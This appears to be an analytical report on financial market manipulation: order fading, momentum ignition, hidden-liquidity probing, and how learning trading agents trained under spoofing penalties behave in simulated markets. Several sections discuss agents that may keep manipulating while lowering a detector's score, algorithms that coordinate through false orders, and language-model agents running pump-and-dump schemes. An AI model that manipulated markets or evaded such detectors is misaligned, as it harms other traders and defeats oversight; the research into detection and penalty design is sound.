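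These totals combine cancellations by everyone in the market, including market makers that had not traded but changed their prices after seeing someone else's trade. Van Kervel also found new buy orders after purchases, which suggests that traders were revising their estimates of the share's value, not just withdrawing duplicates.

To separate these explanations, a researcher has to follow individual traders across exchanges. *Duplicated Orders, Swift Cancellations, and Fast Market Making in Fragmented Markets* (Degryse, De Winne and colleagues, 2025) does this using anonymous identifiers that European regulators had collected for each market participant. Its data come from May 2013 and cover 91 European stocks on their main exchanges and three alternatives.

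When someone filled a trader's order on one exchange, Degryse and colleagues measured how much of the same trader's depth disappeared from another within about ten milliseconds:

cancelled quantity = quantity before − quantity after − quantity executed.

If a trader shows 300 shares before the trade and 50 afterwards, and other traders have bought 40 in between, the cancelled quantity is 210. On average, traders cancelled an amount equal to 19 per cent of the size of the original trade on each other exchange where they had similar orders, and 59 per cent across all of them. But this kind of depth made up only about 4 per cent of the total displayed across exchanges, so an investor who simply adds up the visible depth will overestimate what is available, but usually not by much.

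Degryse and colleagues attribute most of the pattern to market making. High-frequency traders and firms trading for themselves cancelled the most. Traders duplicated orders slightly less when they held a large position, so they don't seem to have used duplicates to sell unwanted shares quickly. Duplication also fell when many investors sent orders to several exchanges at once, since a market maker then risks selling the same 300 shares three times.

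The losses to other traders were small and uneven. More duplication by high-frequency traders on the main exchanges was associated with higher costs for other algorithmic traders and very slightly higher costs for slow traders. Algorithmic traders paid less on the alternative exchanges, and high-frequency traders paid less everywhere. These averages give little support to the idea that disappearing depth is mostly a trick, but they could still include a few traders who never intended to honor their displayed orders.

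Order fading and spoofing both make supply or demand look larger than it is. But a penalty based on Nandi and colleagues' spoofing pattern would miss the market maker in the example, because each offer is too small and the sale is on the same side of the book as the cancelled offers. To recognize the sequence, a detector would have to combine records from several exchanges, with clocks accurate to a few milliseconds. Even then, it would need a way to distinguish deception from ordinary market making.

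Fading seems a more likely next step than quote stuffing for a fast agent that makes markets on several exchanges. Each duplicate offer makes a sale a little more likely, so training can reinforce the strategy gradually. The agent would probably learn to duplicate orders even without a spoofing penalty, because duplication is profitable in ordinary market making, but the penalty might affect how much it duplicates them. If it can no longer place one large false order, it may still profit by placing orders across the exchanges that add up to more than it wants to trade, especially if other traders respond to the total. García Arenas's model makes this more plausible, since his market maker can profit from misleading orders even when it is willing to have them filled.

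An agent confined to one exchange can't use order fading, and an agent that takes a second to act will usually cancel too late. These claims are also inferences, because Van Kervel and Degryse et al. studied firms already active in the market, not agents trained under a spoofing penalty.

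## How do momentum ignition and probing for hidden orders work?

Spoofing, quote stuffing and order fading all rely on orders that the trader cancels. A trader can also exploit others with orders that execute, so a penalty for suspicious cancellations may never apply. In momentum ignition, the trader starts a price move that others will follow, then closes a position at their expense. In hidden-liquidity probing, also called pinging, the trader sends small orders to find large ones that the book does not show.

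### Starting a price move

In momentum ignition, a firm takes a position early, say by buying shares, and then sends a rapid series of orders and trades to drive the price up. If other traders join in, the firm sells its shares at the higher price. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described this strategy in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) and asked the public whether it was a significant problem.

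Some of these followers may be algorithms that mistake the burst of activity for real demand, much as they might mistake a spoofer's orders for it. Others follow without being misled. For example, a stop-loss order is a standing instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level. A firm that gains from falling prices could push the price down to that level, and the stop-loss orders would push it down further. The SEC thought the strategy might do the most harm in thinly traded stocks, where a small volume of trading can move the price.

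The push is profitable only if the followers move the price far enough. In the invented book, buyers bid for 300 shares at 10.00 dollars, 400 at 9.99 and 500 at 9.98, while sellers offer 300 at 10.01 and 400 at 10.02. Suppose a trader has already bought 500 shares at 10.00 with limit orders that waited in the book, and the book has since returned to this state. To push the price up, the trader buys another 700 shares, 300 at 10.01 and 400 at 10.02. The trader now owns 1,200 shares, which cost 12,011 dollars in total.

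If nobody follows, the trader can sell the 1,200 shares only to the buyers already in the book, for 11,986 dollars. That is a loss of 25 dollars before fees. If followers raise every bid by k cents, the same sale brings in 12 dollars more for each cent, so

profit = 12k − 25.

The trader loses one dollar if the price rises two cents and makes 11 dollars if it rises three cents. The early position makes a successful push more profitable. Without it, the trader would own only the 700 shares from the push and would earn six dollars from a rise of three cents. The followers who bought at the higher price lose money if the price falls back after the trader has sold.

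Trades tend to move prices much further than displayed orders do, as in the simulation by Hafsi and colleagues. But a spoofer whose displayed orders attract nobody can usually cancel them at little cost, while a trader who buys to start a rally and attracts too few followers has to sell the unwanted shares at a loss. An agent that learns by trial and error would therefore probably find layering before momentum ignition, unless its simulated market contained many trend followers.

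If the agent did find momentum ignition, a penalty based on Nandi and colleagues' simplest spoofing pattern would do little to stop it, because that pattern covers only cancelled orders and the 700-share purchase executes in full. The version that the SEC describes can also include many rapid cancellations, which a penalty might catch. The agent could then drop the cancellations and rely on the trades alone.

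There is little evidence that traders do this. The SEC offered none, and asked commenters whether any objective signs would reliably identify the strategy. Themis Trading's *“Exploratory Trading” and Momentum Ignition* (2012), a blog post by a brokerage critical of high-frequency trading, cites a Credit Suisse report that called momentum ignition a high-frequency strategy. The bank's definition has the same steps of early position, provocation and exit, but doesn't show how often traders follow them.

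Trading Technologies, which provides surveillance software, advises investigators in its documentation to identify momentum ignition by looking for "igniter" orders followed by trades on the opposite side, on terms the trader would not otherwise have received. Applying this test requires estimating what the price would have done without the igniter orders. An investor who buys because of a rumor, sees the price rise and sells at a profit may leave the same record.

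There is better evidence that some traders follow price moves mechanically. Baltussen, Da and Lammers (2021) studied futures across the major asset classes, with data going back to the 1970s, and found that hedging contributes to price momentum within the day. Some of this hedging comes from leveraged exchange-traded funds. A fund that promises twice the daily return of an index has to buy more after the index rises and sell after it falls, whatever caused the move. But the study concerns whole markets, and doesn't show that anyone started a move to take advantage of such funds.

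Karam (2017) inferred algorithmic trading patterns more indirectly, from the volatility of quotes. Quotes alone don't show who traded or what position they already held. To observe momentum ignition directly, a researcher would need records that follow one account as it builds a position, pushes the price and exits. Regulators have such records, and one economist has used them to study small, unprofitable trades, which are also central to probing.

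### What a small order can reveal

Institutions such as pension funds hide large orders so that the price doesn't move against them. According to the SEC, brokers on exchange floors used to split an order into smaller trades without revealing the total. Funds can now also place hidden orders on exchanges or use dark pools, which are trading systems that don't publish their orders.

Suppose the best bid for a share is 10.00 and the best ask is 10.04, and a pension fund has a hidden order to sell 5,000 shares at 10.02. A firm sends an order to buy 100 shares at 10.02. No sell order is visible at that price, so the firm's order should wait. If it executes immediately, the firm learns that there is a hidden seller at 10.02, but not how many shares are left. If it doesn't execute, the firm cancels it.

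An investor looking for shares would now buy from the fund, and both would benefit. A firm using what the SEC calls an order anticipation strategy instead sells before the fund does. For example, it might sell 1,000 borrowed shares to the buyers at 10.00. The fund, still unable to sell, lowers its price to 9.97. The firm buys 1,000 shares at that price to replace the borrowed ones and earns 30 dollars. It loses two dollars by reselling the 100 shares from its probe at 10.00. Most of the gain comes at the expense of the fund, which could have sold to the buyers at 10.00.

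The hidden order also limits the firm's risk. If the price rises instead, the firm can buy from the fund at 10.02 and lose only two cents a share, provided the order is still there. The SEC therefore compares the large order to a free option.

A successful probe looks like an ordinary small purchase. A failed one leaves a quick cancellation, but the order is far too small to match Nandi and colleagues' spoofing pattern.

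### Eight traders who lost money on small orders

The most detailed evidence comes from Clark-Joseph's *Exploratory Trading* (2012), which used regulatory records that identify the account behind each order in E-mini S&P 500 futures from 17 September to 1 November 2010. He identified 30 high-frequency traders, who took part in 46.7 per cent of the trading volume. The study examines how visible orders, rather than hidden ones, respond to a small trade, but the traders seem to have been doing something similar to probing for hidden orders, paying a little money to learn what the order book doesn't show.

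A trader who trades immediately, instead of waiting in the book, effectively pays half the spread, which in this market was 6.25 dollars a contract. Fees added about 10 to 16 cents, so the price had to move around 6.40 dollars in the trader's favor for the order to break even. Eight of the 30 traders did better than break even on their immediate orders and also outperformed ordinary traders at the same times of day. Their immediate orders earned an average of 7.65 dollars a contract before these costs.

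Yet all eight lost money on their smallest immediate orders. Single-contract orders earned about 3.80 dollars before costs and lost about 2.50 dollars after them. Orders for 20 contracts or fewer made up 61 per cent of the eight traders' immediate orders but less than 5 per cent of the volume. They cost each trader about 7,150 dollars a day, compared with an average daily profit of about 99,000 dollars.

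More than half of the small orders moved the trader further from a neutral position, and the smallest of these lost money too, so the desire to get rid of an unwanted position doesn't explain all such losses.

Clark-Joseph argues that traders used the small orders to get information. They could easily predict whether the next immediate order would be to buy or to sell, because about 75 per cent of the time it was in the same direction as the last one, but predicting how the waiting orders would respond was much harder. If sellers quickly replace the offers that buyers take, further buying hardly moves the price. If they don't, the price will probably rise, and a trader can profit by buying before the others. A trader can cheaply test how sellers will respond by buying one contract and watching the sell side.

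His model expresses this choice in a formula. Let N be the number of contracts the trader can trade after exploring, v the probability of a predictable wave of buying or selling, and u the probability that the waiting orders will not be replaced. If there is a wave and the orders are not replaced, the price moves by one tick. The cost of trading one contract, in ticks, is α. The expected gain from a one-contract exploratory order is then

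Nvu(1 − α) − α.

The first term is the expected profit from the larger trade, and the second is the cost of the exploratory order. The formula assumes that the larger trade would lose money on average if the trader made it without exploring. With the costs of E-mini trading, α is about 0.51. If v is 0.5 and u is 0.2, a trader who can follow up with 50 contracts gains 1.94 ticks (about $24) by exploring, while one who can follow up with only 10 loses 0.02 ticks.

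Other traders can see the small trade and what happens next, but because the market is anonymous, they can't tell whether the trade caused the change in waiting orders or the same news caused both. The trader who sent the order knows why they sent it, so they can learn more from the response.

This led Clark-Joseph to predict that the response to a trader's own small orders would help explain that trader's profits on later, larger orders, but not other traders' profits. The data largely confirmed the prediction. The extra profits he could explain directly covered only 4 to 33 per cent of the losses on small orders, depending on which orders he counted as small, but this calculation omits the bad trades that the information helped the traders avoid. When he simulated a strategy that could also avoid such trades, the extra gains exceeded the losses by about 15 per cent. The simulation used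 the responses to all eight traders' small orders, although no single trader could have identified all of those orders.

The first order has a different purpose in this exploratory trading than in momentum ignition, although Themis Trading equated the two. In momentum ignition, the trader pays to move the price. The small orders that Clark-Joseph studied were very unlikely to move it, since even larger orders in this market rarely exhausted the contracts waiting at the best price. The traders profited from demand that was coming anyway. Clark-Joseph acknowledges that trading ahead of predictable demand could destabilize prices if enough other traders trade in the same direction as price moves.

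### Visible and hidden states

Clark-Joseph studied established traders and had to infer their reasons from their orders. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues instead set the rewards in a model and calculated when spoofing and pinging would be optimal. In the model, a trader in a rising market moves around a small grid by buying and selling two kinds of contract. The trader loses one point for most moves and gains one for reaching the target. One cell is blocked because nobody will take the other side of the trade needed to reach it.

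Spoofing moves the obstacle to a different cell, which can open a shorter route. From one starting point, a spoofer reaches the target in two steps and an honest trader in four. The trader always sees the current state, including the obstacle's position, so this is a Markov decision process, in which the best action depends only on the current state.

In the pinging model, the obstacle represents hidden orders. The trader receives only an observation, and a state with a hidden seller can produce the same observation as a state without one. Pinging is profitable in the first state but may lose money in the second. Because the trader can't always tell such states apart, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. The trader has to choose according to a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state and changes with each observation.

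When honest and manipulative actions cost the same, spoofing was among the best actions in most states, and pinging was among the best after every observation. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues then raised the cost of manipulation. When each spoofing action cost 4.53 points, only honest actions were optimal. Pinging stopped being optimal when it cost 4.91 points. They describe the first increase as a fine and the second as a higher transaction cost, because pinging was not considered illegal. Making manipulation less reliable was less effective, since spoofing remained optimal in some states even when it moved the obstacle only 10 per cent of the time.

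These costs can't be applied to a real market, because they depend on the points and the shape of the grid. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also chose a grid in which manipulation could be optimal, and acknowledge that it might not be in a more complex one. They didn't let one trader choose between spoofing and pinging, so they didn't test whether a fine for spoofing leads to pinging. Still, each strategy can be optimal by itself in their model, and a fine for spoofing wouldn't change the reward for pinging.

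They also point out that a trader could save the transaction costs of probing by inferring hidden orders from the public flow of orders instead. Making probes more expensive might therefore only change how traders look for large orders.

### Manipulation or information gathering?

Scopino (2015), in *The (Questionable) Legality of High-Speed “Pinging” and “Front Running”*, compares pinging in futures markets to sonar. In his account, a high-frequency firm detects that an institution is about to make a large purchase, buys the available contracts first, and resells them at a higher price. CAIA's *A Basis for Pursuing the Pursuers?* reports his view that the practice violates at least four provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act, the main American law on futures trading. Scopino worked for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission but was giving his own opinion.

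The argument that pinging is manipulation is strongest when the trader doesn't want the order to execute. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues define pinging as placing an order without intending to trade and canceling it almost instantly. This is close to spoofing, which also depends on an intent to cancel. However, a probe usually finds a hidden order by trading with it, so a firm that probes must be prepared for some of its orders to execute.

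Those who regard probing as ordinary information gathering can reply that such an order gives nobody a false picture of supply or demand, because the trader makes a real offer and bears the cost if the information turns out to be worthless. The SEC's description of order anticipation also excludes breaches of duty and misuse of a client's confidential information, which the law already prohibits. FOW's *The Clayton Rule on Speed* criticizes vague trading laws and cites Scopino as an example of how far regulators might extend them. It warns that firms will give up sensible strategies that reduce the cost of making markets, which would make trading more expensive for everyone.

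Much of the disagreement is about whether the small order is wrong in itself or only because of what the trader does next. The SEC's distinction suggests judging the next trade. Someone searching for shares buys from the large seller, whereas someone anticipating the seller's trades sells before the seller does. Both may send the same small order, so a rule against it would also affect the honest buyer. A rule about the next trade would be fairer but harder to apply, because detecting a violation would require information about the hidden order. An exchange has this information, as does a developer running a simulated market, but a developer watching an agent trade on a real exchange usually doesn't.

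The effect on the wider market is also uncertain. Clark-Joseph suggests that exploratory trading might help prices adjust. But it produces information about market conditions rather than the asset's value, and ordinary trading might have made some of that information public anyway.

### Spoofing and four alternatives

The last column of this table assumes a penalty based on Nandi and colleagues' simplest spoofing pattern, which requires a large order, a quick cancellation and a trade on the other side of the same book.

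| Strategy | Source of profit | Visible trace | Feature the penalty would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Other traders move the price in response to a false order | A large order, cancelled after a trade on the other side | False orders outside the cut-off points or in a different book |
| Quote stuffing | Other traders use outdated prices | A burst of orders and cancellations | The orders are small, and the profitable trade may be on another exchange |
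| Order fading | Duplicate offers bring a quicker sale and early news of demand | Cancellations on other exchanges just after a trade | Each offer is small, and the trade is on the same side |
| Momentum ignition | Followers extend a price move that the trader started | A series of trades in one direction, then an exit in the other | The orders that start the move execute |
| Hidden-liquidity probing | The trader gets ahead of a large hidden order | Small orders that execute or disappear at once, then a larger trade | The probes are small, and the successful ones execute |

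## What have learning algorithms done in simulated markets when spoofing was penalized?

A penalty for spoofing can leave related strategies profitable, but an agent trained under it might still learn to trade honestly. An experiment Byrd published in 2022 comes close to testing this. He trained the same kind of agent with and without guidance from a spoofing detector, and recorded its profit, the detector's score, and the gains or losses of other traders.

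### A market worth spoofing

Most of the traders in Byrd's simulation ignored the order book. Five hundred placed orders at random around a private estimate of the share's value, and another five hundred bought when the price was below their estimate and sold when it was above. Only ten traders, all high-frequency, read the book. They compared its buy and sell sides to predict the next price move, so a false order could mislead them.

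Byrd first wrote a spoofer by hand. It bought shares at a reasonable price, placed bids just below the best bid, and kept moving them so they stayed near the best price without executing. Once the price rose, it sold its shares and cancelled the bids. He simulated 1,160 trading days, 200 of them with the manipulative part of the strategy switched off. Spoofing was profitable at every setting, though less so with small orders. The traders that read the order book lost money, and the fastest of them lost the least. The thousand other traders gained a little, presumably because the book readers could no longer exploit them.

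Byrd also used these runs to train a detector. He cut each trader's record into stretches of 20 actions, where an action is an order or a cancellation that reaches the exchange. This gave about 2.6 million stretches, 3.2 per cent of them from the spoofer. For each action he noted whether it was an order or a cancellation, whether it was on the buy or sell side, the quantity, and the distance from the best price. The first two were enough, since a neural network that used only these raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing in a test on about 520,000 stretches.

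The detector was therefore almost perfect at recognizing spoofing in these tests, but every example of spoofing came from one hand-written strategy. The tests don't show whether such a detector would recognize a different one. It also ignores quantity, so a bid for 2,500 shares has the same effect on its score as a bid for 100.

The learning agent could take six actions:

- buy a fixed number of shares immediately;
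- bid for shares slightly below the current price;
- sell all its shares;
- cancel all its waiting orders;
- replace a waiting bid with a new one;
- do nothing.

None of these actions is manipulative by itself. The agent chose between them using at most seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether it owned shares and whether a sale would reach its profit target. Because seven such facts allow only 128 situations, Byrd could use Q-learning, a simple method that keeps an estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each situation and updates it after every step.

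### Two ways to use the detector

Byrd tried two forms of guidance. In reward shaping, he reduced the reward for a profitable sale according to the detector's score, s, for the agent's last 20 actions:

r′ = r × (1 − s)

The score lies between 0 and 1. With a score of 0.9, a profit of 600 dollars counts as 60 dollars.

A subtracted penalty can make spoofing worse than doing nothing, but this formula can't turn a profitable sale into a loss. If an honest sale earns 5 dollars, the agent still prefers a 600-dollar spoof with a score of 0.9. It prefers the honest sale only when the score is above 1 − 5/600, or about 0.992. (The ratio of 5 to 600 is close to the ratio between honest and spoofing profits in Byrd's results.)

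The formula also gives the agent a reason to look less like the spoofer in the training examples. If it lowers its score from 0.99 to 0.90 without losing profit, its reward becomes ten times as large. Training in small steps could therefore lead it toward sequences that still mislead other traders but receive a lower score.

The second form, action reranking, leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses. Before each decision, the program adds each available action in turn to the agent's recent history and calculates the detector's score for the result. The agent then picks action a with probability

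P(a) = e^(Q(a)(1 − s(a))) / Σ e^(Q(b)(1 − s(b))),

where Q(a) is the estimated long-term reward of the action, s(a) is the score it would lead to, and the sum runs over all available actions b. Suppose there are only two actions, with estimates of 2 and 1. Without the detector, the agent picks the first one 73 per cent of the time. If the first would lead to a score of 0.9 and the second to a score of 0, that falls to 31 per cent. The agent may still learn that spoofing is profitable, since its estimates come from the unmodified reward, but it acts on this knowledge less often.

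### Profits, scores and losses

The table gives averages per simulated day, with money in dollars. Byrd reported the fastest book reader separately from the other nine. The column for those nine gives the average per trader.

| Agent in the market | Its profit | Detector score | Nine slower book readers | Fastest book reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest policy | 517 | 0.000 | −1,654 | 1,985 |
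| Learning agent that cannot cancel | 405 | 0.000 | −1,776 | 2,123 |
| Fixed spoofing policy | 48,627 | 0.842 | −158,853 | −14,827 |
| Unconstrained learning agent | 61,764 | 0.755 | −756,587 | −214,718 |
| Agent guided by reranking | 21,871 | 0.043 | −83,964 | −12,070 |
| Agent guided by reward shaping | 19,987 | 0.072 | −86,130 | −10,882 |

The unconstrained agent learned to spoof within ten simulated days. The profit in the table comes from runs where it bid for 2,500 shares at a time. With bids for 1,500 shares, it earned $120,997, almost twice as much. It also had rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when other traders filled its false orders.

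Guidance reduced the agents' profit by about two thirds and their detector scores by more than nine tenths, but they still earned about forty times as much as the honest policy.

### Did the guided agents stop manipulating?

Byrd concludes that the guided agents made high profits without learning to spoof. Several of his results support this, since the agents' scores were low, the catastrophic losses disappeared, and the other traders' results became much less volatile. Byrd had also expected a guided agent to earn more than one that couldn't cancel, because it had more actions to choose from, such as waiting to buy at a lower price instead of always paying the best ask.

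The guided agents may also have kept part of the profit from manipulation by acting in ways that the detector didn't recognize. Byrd doesn't propose this; it is an inference from his table, based mainly on the results of the book readers. The nine slower ones lost 1,654 dollars each when they traded alongside the honest policy, but about 84,000 to 86,000 dollars alongside the guided agents. The fastest went from a small gain to a loss of more than 10,000 dollars.

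Multiplying the averages by the number of traders in each group shows how money moved between the groups. With the reranking agent in the market, the ten book readers together lost about 768,000 dollars a day. The agent gained about 22,000 dollars, and nearly all the rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the book. The unconstrained agent caused a similar but larger transfer. Losses of this size are hard to explain unless the book readers were still reacting to the guided agents' bids.

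A large bid from someone who really wants to buy can mislead a book reader just as a false one can, but neither of the honest traders Byrd used for comparison placed bids that waited in the book. The fixed policy always bought immediately, and the learning agent that couldn't cancel also couldn't bid below the current price. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much an honest trader with all six actions would earn, or how much the book readers would lose to one.

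The guided agents may also have occasionally spoofed in the familiar way, since the detector's scores for them weren't zero. If profit from spoofing rises in proportion to the detector's score, this would account for roughly $3,500 of the reranking agent's profit and $5,900 of the other agent's. That would still leave $18,400 and $14,100 unexplained, each far more than the honest policy earned.

Byrd's agent had little room to disguise itself, which counts against the second reading. It couldn't choose the size or price of each bid, only when to take each of the six actions. But timing might have been enough, because the detector looks for a pattern of orders and cancellations. An agent that left its bid in the book longer, instead of repeatedly replacing it, might have received a lower score while still influencing the book readers.

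The second reading fits the figures at least as well as the first. Byrd says he equates spoofing with a high detector score, and that guidance can only prevent behavior the detector recognizes. He recommends using several detectors together.

### An experiment that could decide

A researcher could test where the guided agents' profit came from by hiding their waiting bids from the ten book readers while still letting other traders fill those bids. The agents should keep most of their profit if it came from buying at lower prices, and lose most of it if it came from the book readers' reactions to the bids. Training a new agent with all six actions under these conditions would also provide the missing honest comparison.

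To show that the penalty caused a change of strategy, the researcher would need a second measurement, such as how often the agent sells shares while displaying a large bid, whatever it does with the bid afterwards. If the penalized agent did this more often than the unconstrained agent, that would suggest it had replaced one form of manipulation with another. If both did it equally often, the penalty would have failed to stop this conduct but would not have caused it.

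Neither Byrd's 2022 experiment nor the two models discussed below included this comparison. Byrd cites a related 2020 study in which Wang and Wellman trained a spoofer to disguise its orders as market making and trained a detector to identify the disguised orders. Avoiding detection was an explicit goal for their spoofer but not for Byrd's agent, although a reward that falls as the detector's score rises may have a similar effect.

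### How large must a fine be?

In *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets*, Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) calculated how an investor's best strategy changes as the expected fine for spoofing rises. The investor has five minutes to sell 30 shares of Intel. It can offer shares at the best ask and wait, or sell immediately for a lower price. While it waits, it can place false bids at the best bid to make demand look stronger.

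The calculation uses Nasdaq data from October 2017. When the buy side was much heavier than the sell side, market orders to buy Intel shares arrived about 0.27 times a second, compared with about 0.05 times a second when the sell side was heavier. The price was also more likely to rise. False bids therefore help the investor wait for buyers and sell more shares at higher prices. But the investor risks having to buy shares it doesn't want, and pays a fine for each second it spoofs.

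Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang simulated 10,000 sales for each of three fines. The revenue in this table is before the fine.

| Fine per second of spoofing | Average revenue | Gain over honest selling | Shares bought through false bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,011.82 | $12.13 | 9.6 |
| 2.7 cents | $3,006.76 | $7.07 | 4.5 |
| 4 cents | $2,999.69 | $0.00 | 0 |

A fine of 4 cents a second would make five minutes of continuous spoofing cost 12 dollars, almost exactly what spoofing gains when there is no fine, so the investor sells honestly. At 2.7 cents, it still spoofs, but less often. At 0.45 cents, it spoofs in most situations but stops when it has few shares left to sell, because the benefit of a higher price is then too small. A moderate fine may thus teach an agent to spoof selectively.

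When other traders filled its false bids, the investor often resold the unwanted shares at a profit, which contributed to the gain from spoofing.

The dollar amounts probably exaggerate what a spoofer could earn, because the model assumes that other traders fully believe the false bids. In one simulation without a fine, spoofing had raised the price by about 52 cents, or 52 ticks, after five minutes. Hafsi and colleagues' estimate for share-index futures is 6 per cent of a tick, which suggests a much weaker response. If the response is weaker, a smaller fine would be enough.

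The model can't show whether a fine leads the investor to another form of manipulation, because the only alternative to spoofing is honest selling. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang leave three other forms for later research: false bids inside the spread, layering, and cooperation between investors, in which one places the false orders and another sells. Adding any of these to the model without a fine for it would show whether the investor switches.

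### A market maker that learns to manipulate

Byrd's spoofing agent tried to avoid having its false orders filled, but Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, found a case in which a manipulator may want such orders filled. They modelled a market maker that lets a learning algorithm choose its orders. García Arenas developed the model further in his 2025 thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*.

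At each step, the algorithm can place a small or large limit order to buy or sell, buy or sell one share immediately, or do nothing. Unexecuted limit orders disappear before the next step. If the algorithm, which acts as a market maker, has shares to sell, it may place a large buy order, which makes the buy side of the book look heavier, and then offer a share for sale in the next step. Each action is harmless on its own, but taking them in this order is manipulative.

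The large order can help because offers to sell fill faster when the buy side is heavier. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, an offer of Intel shares at the best ask had a 1.6 per cent chance of being filled within a second when the sell side was heavier and a 5.6 per cent chance when the buy side was heavier. For Tesla shares, the chance rose proportionally less, from 26 to 32 per cent.

Against this benefit, the algorithm has to weigh the risk that someone fills the large order and leaves the market maker with even more shares. Its reward at each step is

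change in wealth − αq²,

where q is the number of shares it holds and α (alpha) measures how much the market maker dislikes holding them. If α is 0.001, holding two shares costs 0.004 and holding three costs 0.009.

The value of α determines both whether the algorithm manipulates and whether it does better when the large order is filled. When α is low, the algorithm does better if someone fills the order, because it is likely to resell the share quickly and earn the spread. At a higher α, the algorithm still manipulates but does better if nobody fills the order, which is the case García Arenas calls spoofing. A penalty that applied only to unfilled orders would miss the manipulation whenever someone filled the large order, which is the better outcome for the algorithm when α is low.

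If α is high enough, manipulation is never the best strategy. This suggests an unusual remedy, since a developer could remove the incentive to manipulate without describing any pattern of orders. García Arenas derives a value of α above which the algorithm can't learn to manipulate in a given state of the book. For a market maker that owns one share, it is

[(p_b − p_a)ϑ/2 + ϑ/m] / (p_a + 3p_b),

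where ϑ (theta) is the spread, and p_b and p_a are the chances that orders to buy and to sell will fill in the next step. The book has three states: heavier on the buy side, heavier on the sell side, or balanced. The smallest probability of going from any one of them to any other, or of staying in the same one, is m.

With three states, m can't be more than one third, so the formula gives a value above 0.6 times the spread. But García Arenas notes that in practice α has to be several orders of magnitude smaller than the spread, or the market maker won't make markets. The guarantee therefore applies only to a market maker that would hardly trade. Manipulation may stop at a lower α, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the α needed, but the developer would have to find that point separately for each market.

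For all six Nasdaq stocks in the study, manipulation was optimal for some values of α. The study calculated the best strategy using probabilities estimated from the data and did not have an algorithm trade on Nasdaq. The model assumes that a large order usually tilts the book and that nobody fills more than one share of it. If other traders learned to ignore such orders, the probabilities would change.

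García Arenas also notes in the thesis that an order set to expire automatically after a short time can mislead other traders in the same way as one that is cancelled. This is a gap in the American legal definition of spoofing, which refers to an intent to cancel. Detectors that rely on cancellations, such as Byrd's, have the same gap.

The 2023 paper added a second market maker with its own learning algorithm. When both algorithms learned while trading, they began to coordinate, sometimes by taking advantage of each other's false orders. One could then profit from a large order placed by the other, and neither account's record would necessarily show the whole sequence. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) argues more generally that researchers can't understand learning traders by studying each one in isolation, because each adapts to a market that includes the others. A penalty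 that works on a single agent in a simulator may therefore work less well when several agents trade together.

### Adding words to the list of actions

All of these agents could influence other traders only through orders and trades. In 2025, Byrd gave a trading agent control of a large language model as well, in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*. He was interested in the "pump and dump", in which someone buys shares, spreads favorable messages to raise the price, and then sells. Byrd argues that an agent can now learn to manipulate prices by generating and sending text, possibly without its developer intending it. He returned to the subject later that year in *The Accidental Pump and Dump*.

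A language model gives the agent a new way to influence the price, as the second market did in the worked example. In a pump and dump, the agent's only orders may be a purchase and a later sale. Byrd's honest policy from 2022 traded the same way and scored 0.000. The agent misleads other traders through its messages, which a detector trained on orders and cancellations doesn't process.

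## Have real traders changed patterns after a rule or a warning?

Trading firms also adjust to rules, and court or agency records sometimes describe what a firm did before and after a warning. These records leave out firms that heeded the warning, because the regulator had no reason to sue them, and firms that moved to a pattern nobody recognized. The records can therefore show that traders sometimes look for a way around a rule, but not how often.

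### Two American cases

Avalon, a day-trading firm based in Kyiv, used traders in Eastern Europe and Asia and reached American exchanges through Lek Securities, a New York broker. In March 2017 the SEC sued both firms over two schemes, which its *Litigation Release No. 24639* (2019) summarizes. One was layering, and the other was what the SEC called cross-market manipulation, in which Avalon traded shares to influence the price of options, contracts whose value depends on the share price. The SEC complaint alleged hundreds of thousands of instances of layering between December 2010 and September 2016. A court opinion in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Lek Securities Corporation et al* put the alleged profits from the two schemes at more than 28 million dollars.

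The broker Lek used software to prevent layering. According to the SEC, it relaxed these controls after Avalon complained. Avalon brought in more commissions and fees than any other customer. The National Law Review reported that the SEC also alleged that Sergey Pustelnik had asked for the change and the broker's chief executive, Samuel Lek, had approved it. Pustelnik allegedly worked for the broker while hiding his controlling interest in Avalon.

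If the allegation is right, Avalon could get its broker to loosen the controls, so it didn't need a strategy that evaded them. A simulated agent normally can't influence its penalty this way, but a profitable customer may have a lot of sway over its broker.

The dates give little support to the idea that the second scheme, cross-market trading, replaced layering, though it looks more like substitution. Regulators began warning Lek about the cross-market trading in August 2012, when the alleged layering had been going on for about 20 months. The layering then continued for another four years, so Avalon seems to have used the two schemes side by side. To establish substitution, the SEC would have needed to show that layering fell as cross-market trading rose, preferably soon after a warning or a block.

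The traders may also have changed brokers. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, traced the Avalon account to an earlier firm, Genesis Securities, where Pustelnik had worked. The account was part of a larger one there that FINRA was investigating. A trader can keep the same strategy by moving from a broker under scrutiny to a more permissive one, but the account's history alone doesn't show that the traders moved for this reason.

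Lek Securities and its chief executive settled before trial and admitted that the trading had occurred and was manipulative, the SEC reported. A jury then found Avalon, Pustelnik and Avalon's named owner, Nathan Fayyer, liable. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Lek Securities Corporation et al*, Judge Cote (2021) noted that the three had earlier been ordered to jointly give up about $4.5 million, plus interest. Each also received a $7.5 million penalty, and an appeals court affirmed the judgment in June 2022, according to the SEC (2022). The jury did not decide why Avalon used two schemes.

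The case against Igor Oystacher and his Chicago firm, 3Red Trading, contains even less evidence of a change in strategy. They traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. In October 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued them for spoofing on at least 51 days between December 2011 and January 2014, all after Congress had outlawed the practice. LeapRate's *CFTC seeks civil monetary penalties, trading and registration bans, and permanent injunctions* reports that the alleged spoofing involved at least five products on at least four exchanges.

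The CFTC later asserted that the scheme had continued until at least February 2016, four months after it sued. If so, neither the ban nor the lawsuit had stopped the spoofing by then.

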